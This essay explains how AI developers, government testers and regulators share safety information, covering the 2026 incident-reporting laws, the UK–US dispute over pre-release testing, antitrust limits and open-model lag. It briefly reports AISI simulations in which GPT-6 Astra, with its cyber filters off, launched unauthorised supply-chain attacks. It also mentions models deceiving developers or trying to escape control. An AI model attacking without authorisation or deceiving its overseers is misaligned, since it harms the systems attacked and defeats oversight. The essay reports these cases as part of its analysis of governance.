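# How institutions that govern AI can share information so that none gains a lasting advantage

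## Who governs AI systems, and what each of them knows

AI governance is the set of decisions about how to build, test, release and use powerful AI systems. The companies that develop the systems make many of these decisions, and government testers, regulators, standards bodies and international organisations make others. The term *governing institution* covers all of these bodies. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the pace of frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), starts from the observation that no single body controls the field and that each has a means of influence the others lack.

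Knowledge is just as scattered among these institutions, since each has private information, meaning information the others lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and watch for new risks. It also found that companies along the supply chain share too little information for anyone to tell which risks are most likely or most serious.

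The proposal that such bodies share what they know predates today's AI systems. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, defined collaboration in the oversight of AI as "the exchange of reliable information and commitments" between stakeholders such as governments and companies. They expected a committee drawn from several institutions to be less likely than a single institution to take a grave risk, either accidentally or deliberately.

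### What each institution learns first

A developer knows about its unreleased models before anyone else does. A company can use a model internally while public records cover only the previous one, and some models are never released. The developer also holds the training data, the design documents and the logs of how people use the system. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven such sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who request evidence from them. The list includes computing power and in-house software tools because outsiders often need both to interpret the rest.

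A government tester learns its own test results first. In August 2026 the US government settled the details of voluntary tests that measure how well the most advanced American models can hack, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official who announced this did not explain how the government would report the results. Such a tester sees only what developers submit, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

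Regulators tend to be the first to receive incident reports. Developers in California send theirs to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The page for Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential portal for reports of critical safety incidents and for summaries, normally quarterly, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the underlying bill, developers have 15 days to report an incident. Regulators cannot easily learn which internal systems exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a system's training, capabilities and use to show that the system falls under its authority, but cannot compel the company to provide those facts until it has done so.

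Standards bodies and international organisations have less direct access to the models but get information from more companies. A standards body learns from many firms which practices they think they can follow. An international reporting scheme, such as the one the G7 countries run, shows how much practices differ between developers.

### Three institutions and a dangerous finding

In a hypothetical case, developer A leads the field, and developer B is some way behind and wants to catch up. Public tester C sees only the models that each developer chooses to submit for testing. A has found that one of its unreleased models can discover and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Neither B nor C knows this yet.

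Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in common software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from that announcement and mathematically models a laboratory A that must decide whether to warn the world while laboratory B is watching.

If A decides to speak, it has four different things it could share:

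- **Evidence** is material that others can examine for themselves. A could hand over the records of its tests, or give C access to the model so that C can repeat them.
- **Beliefs** are probabilities. A might put the chance that an untrained person could do serious damage with the model at 70 per cent.
- **Technical know-how** is knowledge of how to produce the result, such as the training method behind the capability.
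- **Intentions** are plans, for instance to hold the model back until software makers have repaired the flaws. An intention that A binds itself to keep is a commitment, the other half of Critch and Krueger's definition.

C needs the evidence and the intentions, and has little use for a training recipe. B would value the know-how most. In practice, it is hard to release one kind of information without revealing some of another. Anthropic's announcement combined a warning with summaries of benchmark scores and a plan for restricted access, while the details of unrepaired flaws went through a separate, coordinated process. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which shows that a competitor may interpret a safety warning as promotion. Ding's model leaves out the benchmark scores, so a warning certifies only the danger. The rival still learns something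 about A's progress, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

### Why a conclusion is not the evidence for it

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.2, and a regulator would prepare quite differently for the two.

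Because METR had seen the evidence, it could form its own view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions.

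Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish that judgement. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because evidence of how fast a laboratory is moving may also show others how to move faster. But the redactions mean that outsiders must either trust METR's judgement or do without it.

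Conclusions shared without the evidence behind them are also hard to combine. Suppose A tells C that its model is probably dangerous, and an outside evaluator then tells C the same. C has two reasons for concern if they ran different tests, but only one if they looked at the same test. C cannot tell which is the case from the conclusions alone.

### Copying and irreversibility

Unlike most things that institutions exchange, information can be copied at almost no cost by anyone who holds it. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying the resulting file is cheap, and copying a test report is cheaper still. A can therefore inform C and lose only the value of being the only one to know. C can then inform twenty others just as easily, with or without A's consent. Using the information may still require resources that the recipient lacks. A tester with little computing power could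 receive every file A owns and be unable to run the analyses that matter.

The other property is that nobody can take information back. A can withdraw a model from sale or end a contract, but it cannot make B forget. Even vague news can have lasting effects. Ding cites OpenAI's account of how it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Because A can share information later but cannot undo sharing it, a cautious institution will lean towards waiting, even though software users remain exposed in the meantime.

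### Probability, verification and equilibrium

A *prior* probability is what someone believes before a piece of news arrives, and a *posterior* probability is what they believe once they have taken it into account. Say B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that A has passed an important technical milestone. Say also that laboratories past the milestone find a dangerous capability in 60 per cent of their evaluations, and laboratories short of it in 20 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) Now picture 100 laboratories in A's position. Forty are past the milestone, and 24 of those find a danger. Sixty are short of it, and 12 of those find one. If every laboratory publishes what it finds, a warning from A puts it among 36 laboratories, of which 24 are past the milestone:

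posterior = 24 / (24 + 12) ≈ 67 per cent

The safety warning has raised B's estimate of the chance that A has passed the milestone from 40 to 67 per cent, although A has revealed nothing directly about its progress. If B brings forward its next training run whenever it thinks this is more likely than not, the warning will lead it to do so. B's estimate would rise less if advanced laboratories held back their findings more often than others do, because a published warning would then be weaker evidence of progress.

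A statement is *verifiable* if the listener can check it, and *unverifiable* otherwise. "Our model broke into this program" is verifiable for C if C can run the test itself. "We will not release the model before June" is unverifiable until June. A can conceal a verifiable finding but cannot invent one, whereas it can make an unverifiable promise that it does not intend to keep. In Ding's model, a laboratory with a real finding may warn or keep quiet, and a laboratory without one can only keep quiet, so an outsider who hears nothing cannot tell whether the laboratory has a finding. Verifiability also depends on who is listening. METR could examine figures that the redactions hid from the public.

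An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose A and B each decide whether to share their safety findings, and each values the possible outcomes as follows, again with invented numbers.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A stays silent** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

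A and B would both prefer mutual sharing, worth 3 to each, to mutual silence, worth 1 to each. But A does better by staying silent whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B shares, and 1 instead of 0 if B stays silent. The same holds for B, so mutual silence is the only equilibrium.

Now suppose that a rule, perhaps a penalty that C can impose, cuts from 4 to 2 the reward a laboratory gets for staying silent while the other shares. Mutual sharing becomes an equilibrium, since neither laboratory gains by going silent alone. Mutual silence also remains an equilibrium, because a laboratory that starts sharing alone still falls from 1 to 0. A better rule can therefore make cooperation stable without bringing it about, and the laboratories may still need a way to start sharing at the same time.

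### The design problem

All three institutions could gain if they all shared information. A would be safer if B knew about the danger before building a similar model, and C could warn software makers in time if it had A's evidence. Yet A may fear that a warning will spur B on, and the further ahead A is, the more it has to lose. B would like to read A's findings and keep its own private. C may hesitate to pass on what it learns, in case developers submit less next time. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, draws a general point from the study of human institutions: shared interests do not guarantee cooperation, because participants can enjoy a common good without contributing to it. More sharing is also not always better. Critch and Krueger warned that institutions that collaborate can collude against the public, drift into groupthink, or depend on one another so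 heavily that if one fails, the rest do too. The task is to find rules that give each institution a reason to share what the others need for their decisions, while protecting A's know-how and preventing any lead in knowledge from becoming permanent or any technology from becoming fixed merely because it was ahead at the start.

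## Map the channels that already exist

Anyone who wants to improve how governing institutions share information should first find out what they already share. By late 2026, companies had agreements among themselves, governments were testing some models before release, several laws required incident reports, and institutes in different countries were comparing their methods. These arrangements developed separately, so information that is easily shared through one may never reach an institution that depends on another.

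### How to draw the map

Begin with a list of the institutions, and treat each direction as a separate channel. Developer A may report to tester C without C ever telling A what it concluded. Ten institutions have 90 possible one-way channels, since each could inform nine others, and most will turn out to be empty. For every channel in use, record five things:

- **Who tells whom.** Name the office. A report to a company's own board is a different channel from a report to a regulator.
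- **What passes.** It may be evidence, beliefs, know-how or intentions, and a channel that carries one of these often excludes the rest.
- **When.** A test result that arrives before a release can change the release, while one that arrives afterwards can only help with the consequences.
- **Whether it is compulsory.** A company that volunteers information can stop doing so.
- **Whether the recipient may pass it on.** This decides who else can learn of it.

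The rule for sharing information onward needs the most care, because one channel can feed into another. Suppose A has 15 days to report to C, and C takes another 30 to inform tester D in a second country. D learns of the problem up to 45 days late, or never learns of it if C must keep A's report confidential.

It also helps to date every entry and to separate promised exchanges from working ones, since governments often announce an exchange long before they share any information through it. The table is current as of late 2026. "Unclear" marks details missing from public descriptions.

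| Channel | Who tells whom | What passes | When | Compulsory? | May the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies tell one another | Vulnerabilities, threats, worrying capabilities | Since March 2025 | No | Meant for members |
| Planned industry standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Safety standards | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | No | Unclear |
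| White House accord | Company teams and auditors tell a board committee | Whether safety controls work | Unclear | No | No new duty to tell government |
| US pre-release tests | Developers to US testers | Access to models | Before release | No | Unclear |
| UK pre-release tests | Developers to the AI Security Institute | Access to models, sometimes with safeguards off | Usually before release | No | The institute publishes some results |
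| US incident reports | Developers, apparently to the federal government | Security incidents | Announced 9 October 2026 | Announced as compulsory | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Yes | Within confidentiality rules |
| California law | Developers to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, summaries of internal risk | 15 days for incidents; normally quarterly for summaries | Yes | Incident reports to other public bodies; anonymised yearly summary to the public |
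| New York law | Large developers to the state | Safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Yes, once in force | Unclear |
| International network of institutes | Government institutes tell one another | Testing methods, results of joint tests | From time to time | No | Some results are public |
| UK–Canada partnership | The two governments and their institutes | Capabilities, risks, methods, sensitive reports | Regular exchanges planned | No | Sensitive reports go through intelligence partners' channels |
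| Paris Declaration | Signatory states and companies | Non-sensitive test findings, incident information | Signed 9 November 2026; mechanism undecided | No | Non-sensitive findings are to be public |
| US–China contacts | The two governments | Positions of principle | Occasional | No | Unclear |

### Between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people who misuse them, and capabilities of concern. The agreement gives members a recognised place to take a finding like A's, but it doesn't help developers outside the Forum, even those close to building the same capability.

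Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, apparently called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they intend to set it up without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027. Standards mostly describe settled practice. A company can help write a good standard for testing models without sharing its latest test results, so even a successful body would leave much of A's information private.

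Some cooperation has started without a new organisation. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a Washington briefing in September that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Lehane compared this work to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

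### From companies to governments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company executives signed on 29 September 2026, mostly keeps information inside the companies. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent external auditor that checks them again. All of these report to an independent committee of the company's own board. The signatories from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which adds a channel between competitors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

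Governments learn more from testing models themselves. The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading laboratories have let it test their models before release, always voluntarily. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. AISI has also tested models with their protections switched off. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, testers disabled the filters that block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt without them, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In simulated exercises, the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. Outsiders with access only to the public version would have found this much harder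 to measure.

The American tests whose details the US government settled in August are voluntary too. Incident reporting is the part of the map where law does most of the work, and the duties vary a good deal:

- **European Union.** Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it with fines began in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice fills in the deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other harms.
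- **California.** Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the law behind the confidential portal at the Office of Emergency Services. Its 15-day limit shrinks to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must weigh trade secrets and security before it does. The reports are exempt from public-records requests.
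- **New York.** The RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in late 2026 it belongs on the map as a dotted line.
- **US federal government.** Trump's AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters story. What the duty is worth will depend on its legal force and on how the government defines an incident.

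How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's statute mostly covers events that have killed or injured someone, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that markedly raises the risk of catastrophe. If A discovered that its unreleased model can break into common software, the discovery would usually fit neither category. The state might learn of it only from the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, if A is large enough to owe one and judges that the finding belongs there. A designer who saw only "California: incidents, 15 days" on the map would therefore think the state learns about dangerous capabilities sooner than it does.

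### Between governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have run joint tests, largely to check whether different institutes get the same result from the same model. These tests make the members' evidence easier to combine, but they do not entitle one institute to see the confidential results that a developer gave to another.

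Pairs of governments can go further. On 13 October 2026 the UK and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes that dates from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and pass sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. So far, the two governments only intend to explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges.

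The Paris Declaration reaches more countries and also includes companies. Nine states signed it on 9 November 2026, among them France, Japan, Canada and the UK, along with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records that the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. For serious incidents and early warning signs, they only recognised "the value of" sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration therefore does not set up a channel for urgent warnings.

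The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The documented official contacts between Washington and Beijing have mostly concerned principles. The two governments held talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, a briefing guide for an international dialogue was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026). Statements of principle have some value, but testers in either country cannot check them with their own instruments.

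A government can receive and share information from its own tester much faster than governments share information with each other. On 29 November 2026, AISI sent the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, a letter warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript that records him reading passages to a parliamentary committee the next day and promising to publish the letter that afternoon. The passages he read expressed a belief that the institute itself called highly uncertain. That belief became public within a day, but the tests and company data behind such a belief could not have been shared as freely.

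### The autumn 2026 dispute over who tests first

In the autumn of 2026 one of these channels nearly closed. Anthropic had given AISI a preview of its Mythos model in April, but by summer the US government was paying closer attention to who received such systems. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that the government had at one point stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

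Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited group of approved partners. AISI had not tested it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model, although similar American organisations got access. Anthropic's announcement said the model was available only to US organisations for now and that the company was working with the US government to widen access.

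On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Before then, Anthropic's reported decision to skip UK tests of Mythos 5.1 could have been read as one company's choice about one model, since AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Politico relied on this official and on a person familiar with the matter,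 according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration would again let American developers give AISI early access, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, so the evidence for it is the Telegraph's report. AISI has continued to work with OpenAI's models. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it published on 1 December, reports tests of both models, again with their cyber safeguards disabled. This shows that AISI had privileged access, but not that it received the newer model before release.

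It is less clear whether the White House request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that it did. But the model came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Still, the request could easily have predated the news, especially if it was standing policy. AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra fits such a policy only if American testers had already finished with the model, or if the policy was less uniform than the official suggested.

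The official's request concerned the order of access to the models, not whether Britain would ever get them, but order alone can give one institution an informational advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer opens its model to testers six weeks before release, and tester C goes first and takes four of those weeks. Tester D, which is abroad, has two weeks left. If D's evaluation needs three, its results will arrive a week after the public gets the model, too late to influence the release. C will also have had a month's head start in repairing its own government's systems. D still gets access, but it can no longer do the most useful part of its job. If the same order applies to every new model, D will be at the same disadvantage each time.

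The head start matters more because someone could misuse a model before its release. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a foreign government can face danger from a model its own testers have not yet seen.

Going first also brings bargaining power. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web suggested that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it changed how it regulates online speech, an issue unrelated to testing. Money and skill gave Britain little protection. Bloomberg described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, yet it still depended on companies that another government could ask to wait. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth"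 and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could give AISI more leverage over companies that sell in Britain, but it would not by itself settle what happens when Washington instructs those companies to do the opposite.

The American argument for going first has some merit. A government that receives a model capable of finding flaws in widely used software has good reason to repair its own networks before more people hold a copy, and somebody has to be first. A short, fixed head start would allow for those repairs and do only modest harm to the allies. An open-ended review would harm them more, and it would also harm the US. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced findings about unauthorised attacks that American officials could use. Keeping a capable tester out would deprive everyone of such findings, including the government that had the model first.

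### What competitors may tell each other

A second obstacle is competition law, which limits what A may tell B even when both want to talk. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court can infer an agreement from what competitors say to each other. Exchanging information can itself be illegal. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against box makers for telling one another their prices, although they had not agreed to charge any particular price. EU law has a comparable rule.

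The risk depends largely on the kind of information. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. By the same reasoning, A could probably send B the details of a flaw in a shared software library with little risk. It would be riskier for A to tell B when it plans to release its next model, and riskier still for the two firms to agree to delay their releases, because customers could argue that they had agreed to compete less.

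Chatbot subscribers made that argument on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, from the Associated Press, reports their claim that the companies' leaders in effect reached an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long argument for slowing down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had supported it. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay is very different from signing a contract to hold back a product, and the subscribers would have to show that the leaders did more than hold similar opinions. But even a weak case can make a company's lawyers nervous about its next meeting with rivals.

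The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one, and Lehane took the same position when he described the cooperation already under way. Both positions are reasonable if they refer to different kinds of talks, since companies probably don't need a waiver to share information about attacks but might need one to coordinate a slowdown.

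According to Kitson, a bill in Congress by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and legislators have reportedly added it to a defence bill. The exemption would make A freer to warn B about a cyber danger. As Kitson describes it, though, the exemption is for sharing data, so it may not protect an agreement on when to train or release a model.

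When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists about going further for its November 2026 publication *AI & Antitrust*, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Agencies can revise guidance as they learn what companies exchange. An exemption would protect A and B against private suits like the one in September, which guidance cannot fully do, but it might also protect conduct that has little to do with safety. For now, a cautious company will share technical evidence of danger more readily than its plans, which competitors would need to know before slowing down themselves.

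### Where the map is blank

Some institutions receive nothing. A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum has no right to its members' warnings. Most governments have no institute that tests unreleased frontier models, and a state that has not signed the Paris Declaration can expect little beyond what others publish. The UK has begun to address this. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries and promised to seek an agreement through the G20 group of large economies under which developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Even with AISI's expertise, those countries could test only publicly available models unless they also had access to unreleased ones.

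Others learn late, as AISI did with Mythos 5.1 in September and as any tester that comes second could again. The Californian public will also learn late, by design. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, so an incident that a developer reports in March may not appear until the following year. The summary will omit the developer's name and combine the case with others, so a rival trying to avoid the same failure may not be able to recognise it.

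Summaries cause a similar loss elsewhere. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A developer can learn from that figure that something has changed, but not whether the attackers used its model or how they got past its safeguards. The reports came from the organisations under attack, and the pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen this route by requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A developer could do more with these reports than almost anyone else, because it may be able to match them against its own logs, but no channel in the table is designed to give it the details. Outside evaluators who see a company's private evidence can close some such gaps, but redactions may prevent them from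 passing on what they found.

The largest gap in the table is between the US and China. If an American tester found that a training method made models try to escape control, Chinese developers using that method would need to know, and so would everyone exposed to their models. Of the channels listed, only publication would reliably reach them, and it would reach everyone else at the same time.

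## Decide what would count as a lasting advantage or a locked-in technology

Some gaps on the map do little harm. If tester C learns of a flaw three weeks after developer A does, C is at a disadvantage only for those three weeks. An institution that tried to close every such gap would waste effort, and would probably press A for know-how that only a rival could use. The serious gaps are the ones that widen if nobody acts. Choices of technology can cause a similar problem when everyone adopts a method early and nobody can abandon it alone without losing out. Designers need to recognise both problems while they can still act.

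### A growth test for leads

A lead in knowledge can feed itself. If A's unreleased model helps its engineers run experiments, A learns faster because it is already ahead. Suppose that without sharing the lead would grow by a fraction r each period, and that sharing then closes a fraction s of it. Each period multiplies the lead by

(1 + r)(1 − s)

The lead grows if this number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Say r is 20 per cent a quarter. If sharing closes 10 per cent of the lead, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the lead more than doubles in ten quarters. If sharing closes 25 per cent, the multiplier is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90, and about a third of the lead remains after ten quarters. The break-even point is

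s = r / (1 + r)

which comes to about 16.7 per cent when r is 20 per cent. If a lead grows by half each quarter, sharing has to close a third of it to stop the growth. If it doubles, sharing has to close half.

A's advantage is therefore lasting if being ahead makes A pull further ahead, and if everything that works against the lead, including the ordinary effort of those behind, closes less than r / (1 + r) of it per period. The numbers are invented and the formula is only an illustration. It leaves out several things that matter in practice:

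- Both r and s can change. Easy discoveries run out, which lowers r. A laboratory that has to share may guard its work more closely, and sharing may alter how hard everyone races.
- Knowledge is not one quantity. A may lead in know-how while C leads in evidence about how models fail.
- Progress can come in jumps, so a lead that shrank for two years can reappear in a week.
- A shrinking lead can still do permanent damage if an important decision falls due before it closes.

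Some leads last without being self-reinforcing. Suppose A makes ten new findings a quarter however far ahead it is, and sharing closes 25% of the gap each quarter. The gap settles at 30 findings, because (30 + 10) × 0.75 = 30. A foreign tester that always tests second, as AISI might have under the White House's request, is in roughly this position until the rule changes. A self-reinforcing lead is more urgent because undoing it takes more sharing each quarter.

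There is some evidence that self-feeding leads are possible. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The size of that acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. A faster Anthropic also doesn't imply a growing lead, since its rivals have AI assistance too and r depends only on the difference between them. But Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping its rivals, which suggests that s will be lowest for the knowledge that raises r.

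### The lag of open-weight models

Nobody publishes a measure of how much more one institution knows than another. The nearest public substitute is the lag between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The lag measures the models' ability rather than institutions' knowledge, but know-how accounts for much of it.

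The research group Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. This test is generous to open models, and requiring the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's would lengthen the lag to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points.

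Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that the leading open model on 3 December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

We can learn little about r from a single reading of this kind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day for 29 days, only because nobody released a better open model. Comparing lags on release days avoids this problem. On that basis, Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo in 2026. These four lags show no steady trend.

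The choice of test can determine whether the gap between open and closed models looks small or large at a given time. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a single index and found the widest gap, 9.8 months, one month earlier, with DeepSeek's previous model. It found a gap of 3.4 months by the middle of 2026. The 17-benchmark study also found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch suggests this may be because developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests.

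Even a lag that stayed at exactly four months could hide a growing gap in ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes half the time. This length has grown exponentially. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and found that closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months and that open models trailed by about 4.4 months. The closed model's tasks are then longer by a factor of

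2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the closed leader manages 12-hour tasks, the best open model manages about 7-hour tasks, a gap of 5 hours. After both double, the gap is 10 hours, between 24 and 14. The lag in months and the ratio are unchanged, but the closed model can now do many more tasks that the open one can't. If the pace of progress doubled, the same lag would also raise the ratio, from 1.74 to about 3.

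The pace may have changed. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 the following April. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch re-estimates scores as results come in, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. If they are, closed models gained points about twice as fast in the second period as in the first, and a fixed lag in months would have meant a gap of about twice as many points by the end of the second period.

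Mozilla, however, estimated from its own figures that open models double their task length every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in about eleven months if both trends held. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and calls its calculation simplified. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so nobody can yet check the trend at the task lengths that matter. The safest reading is that the lead in months has not been a lasting advantage, but the lead in ability may have been. All these figures probably understate the lead, because laboratories have unreleased models.

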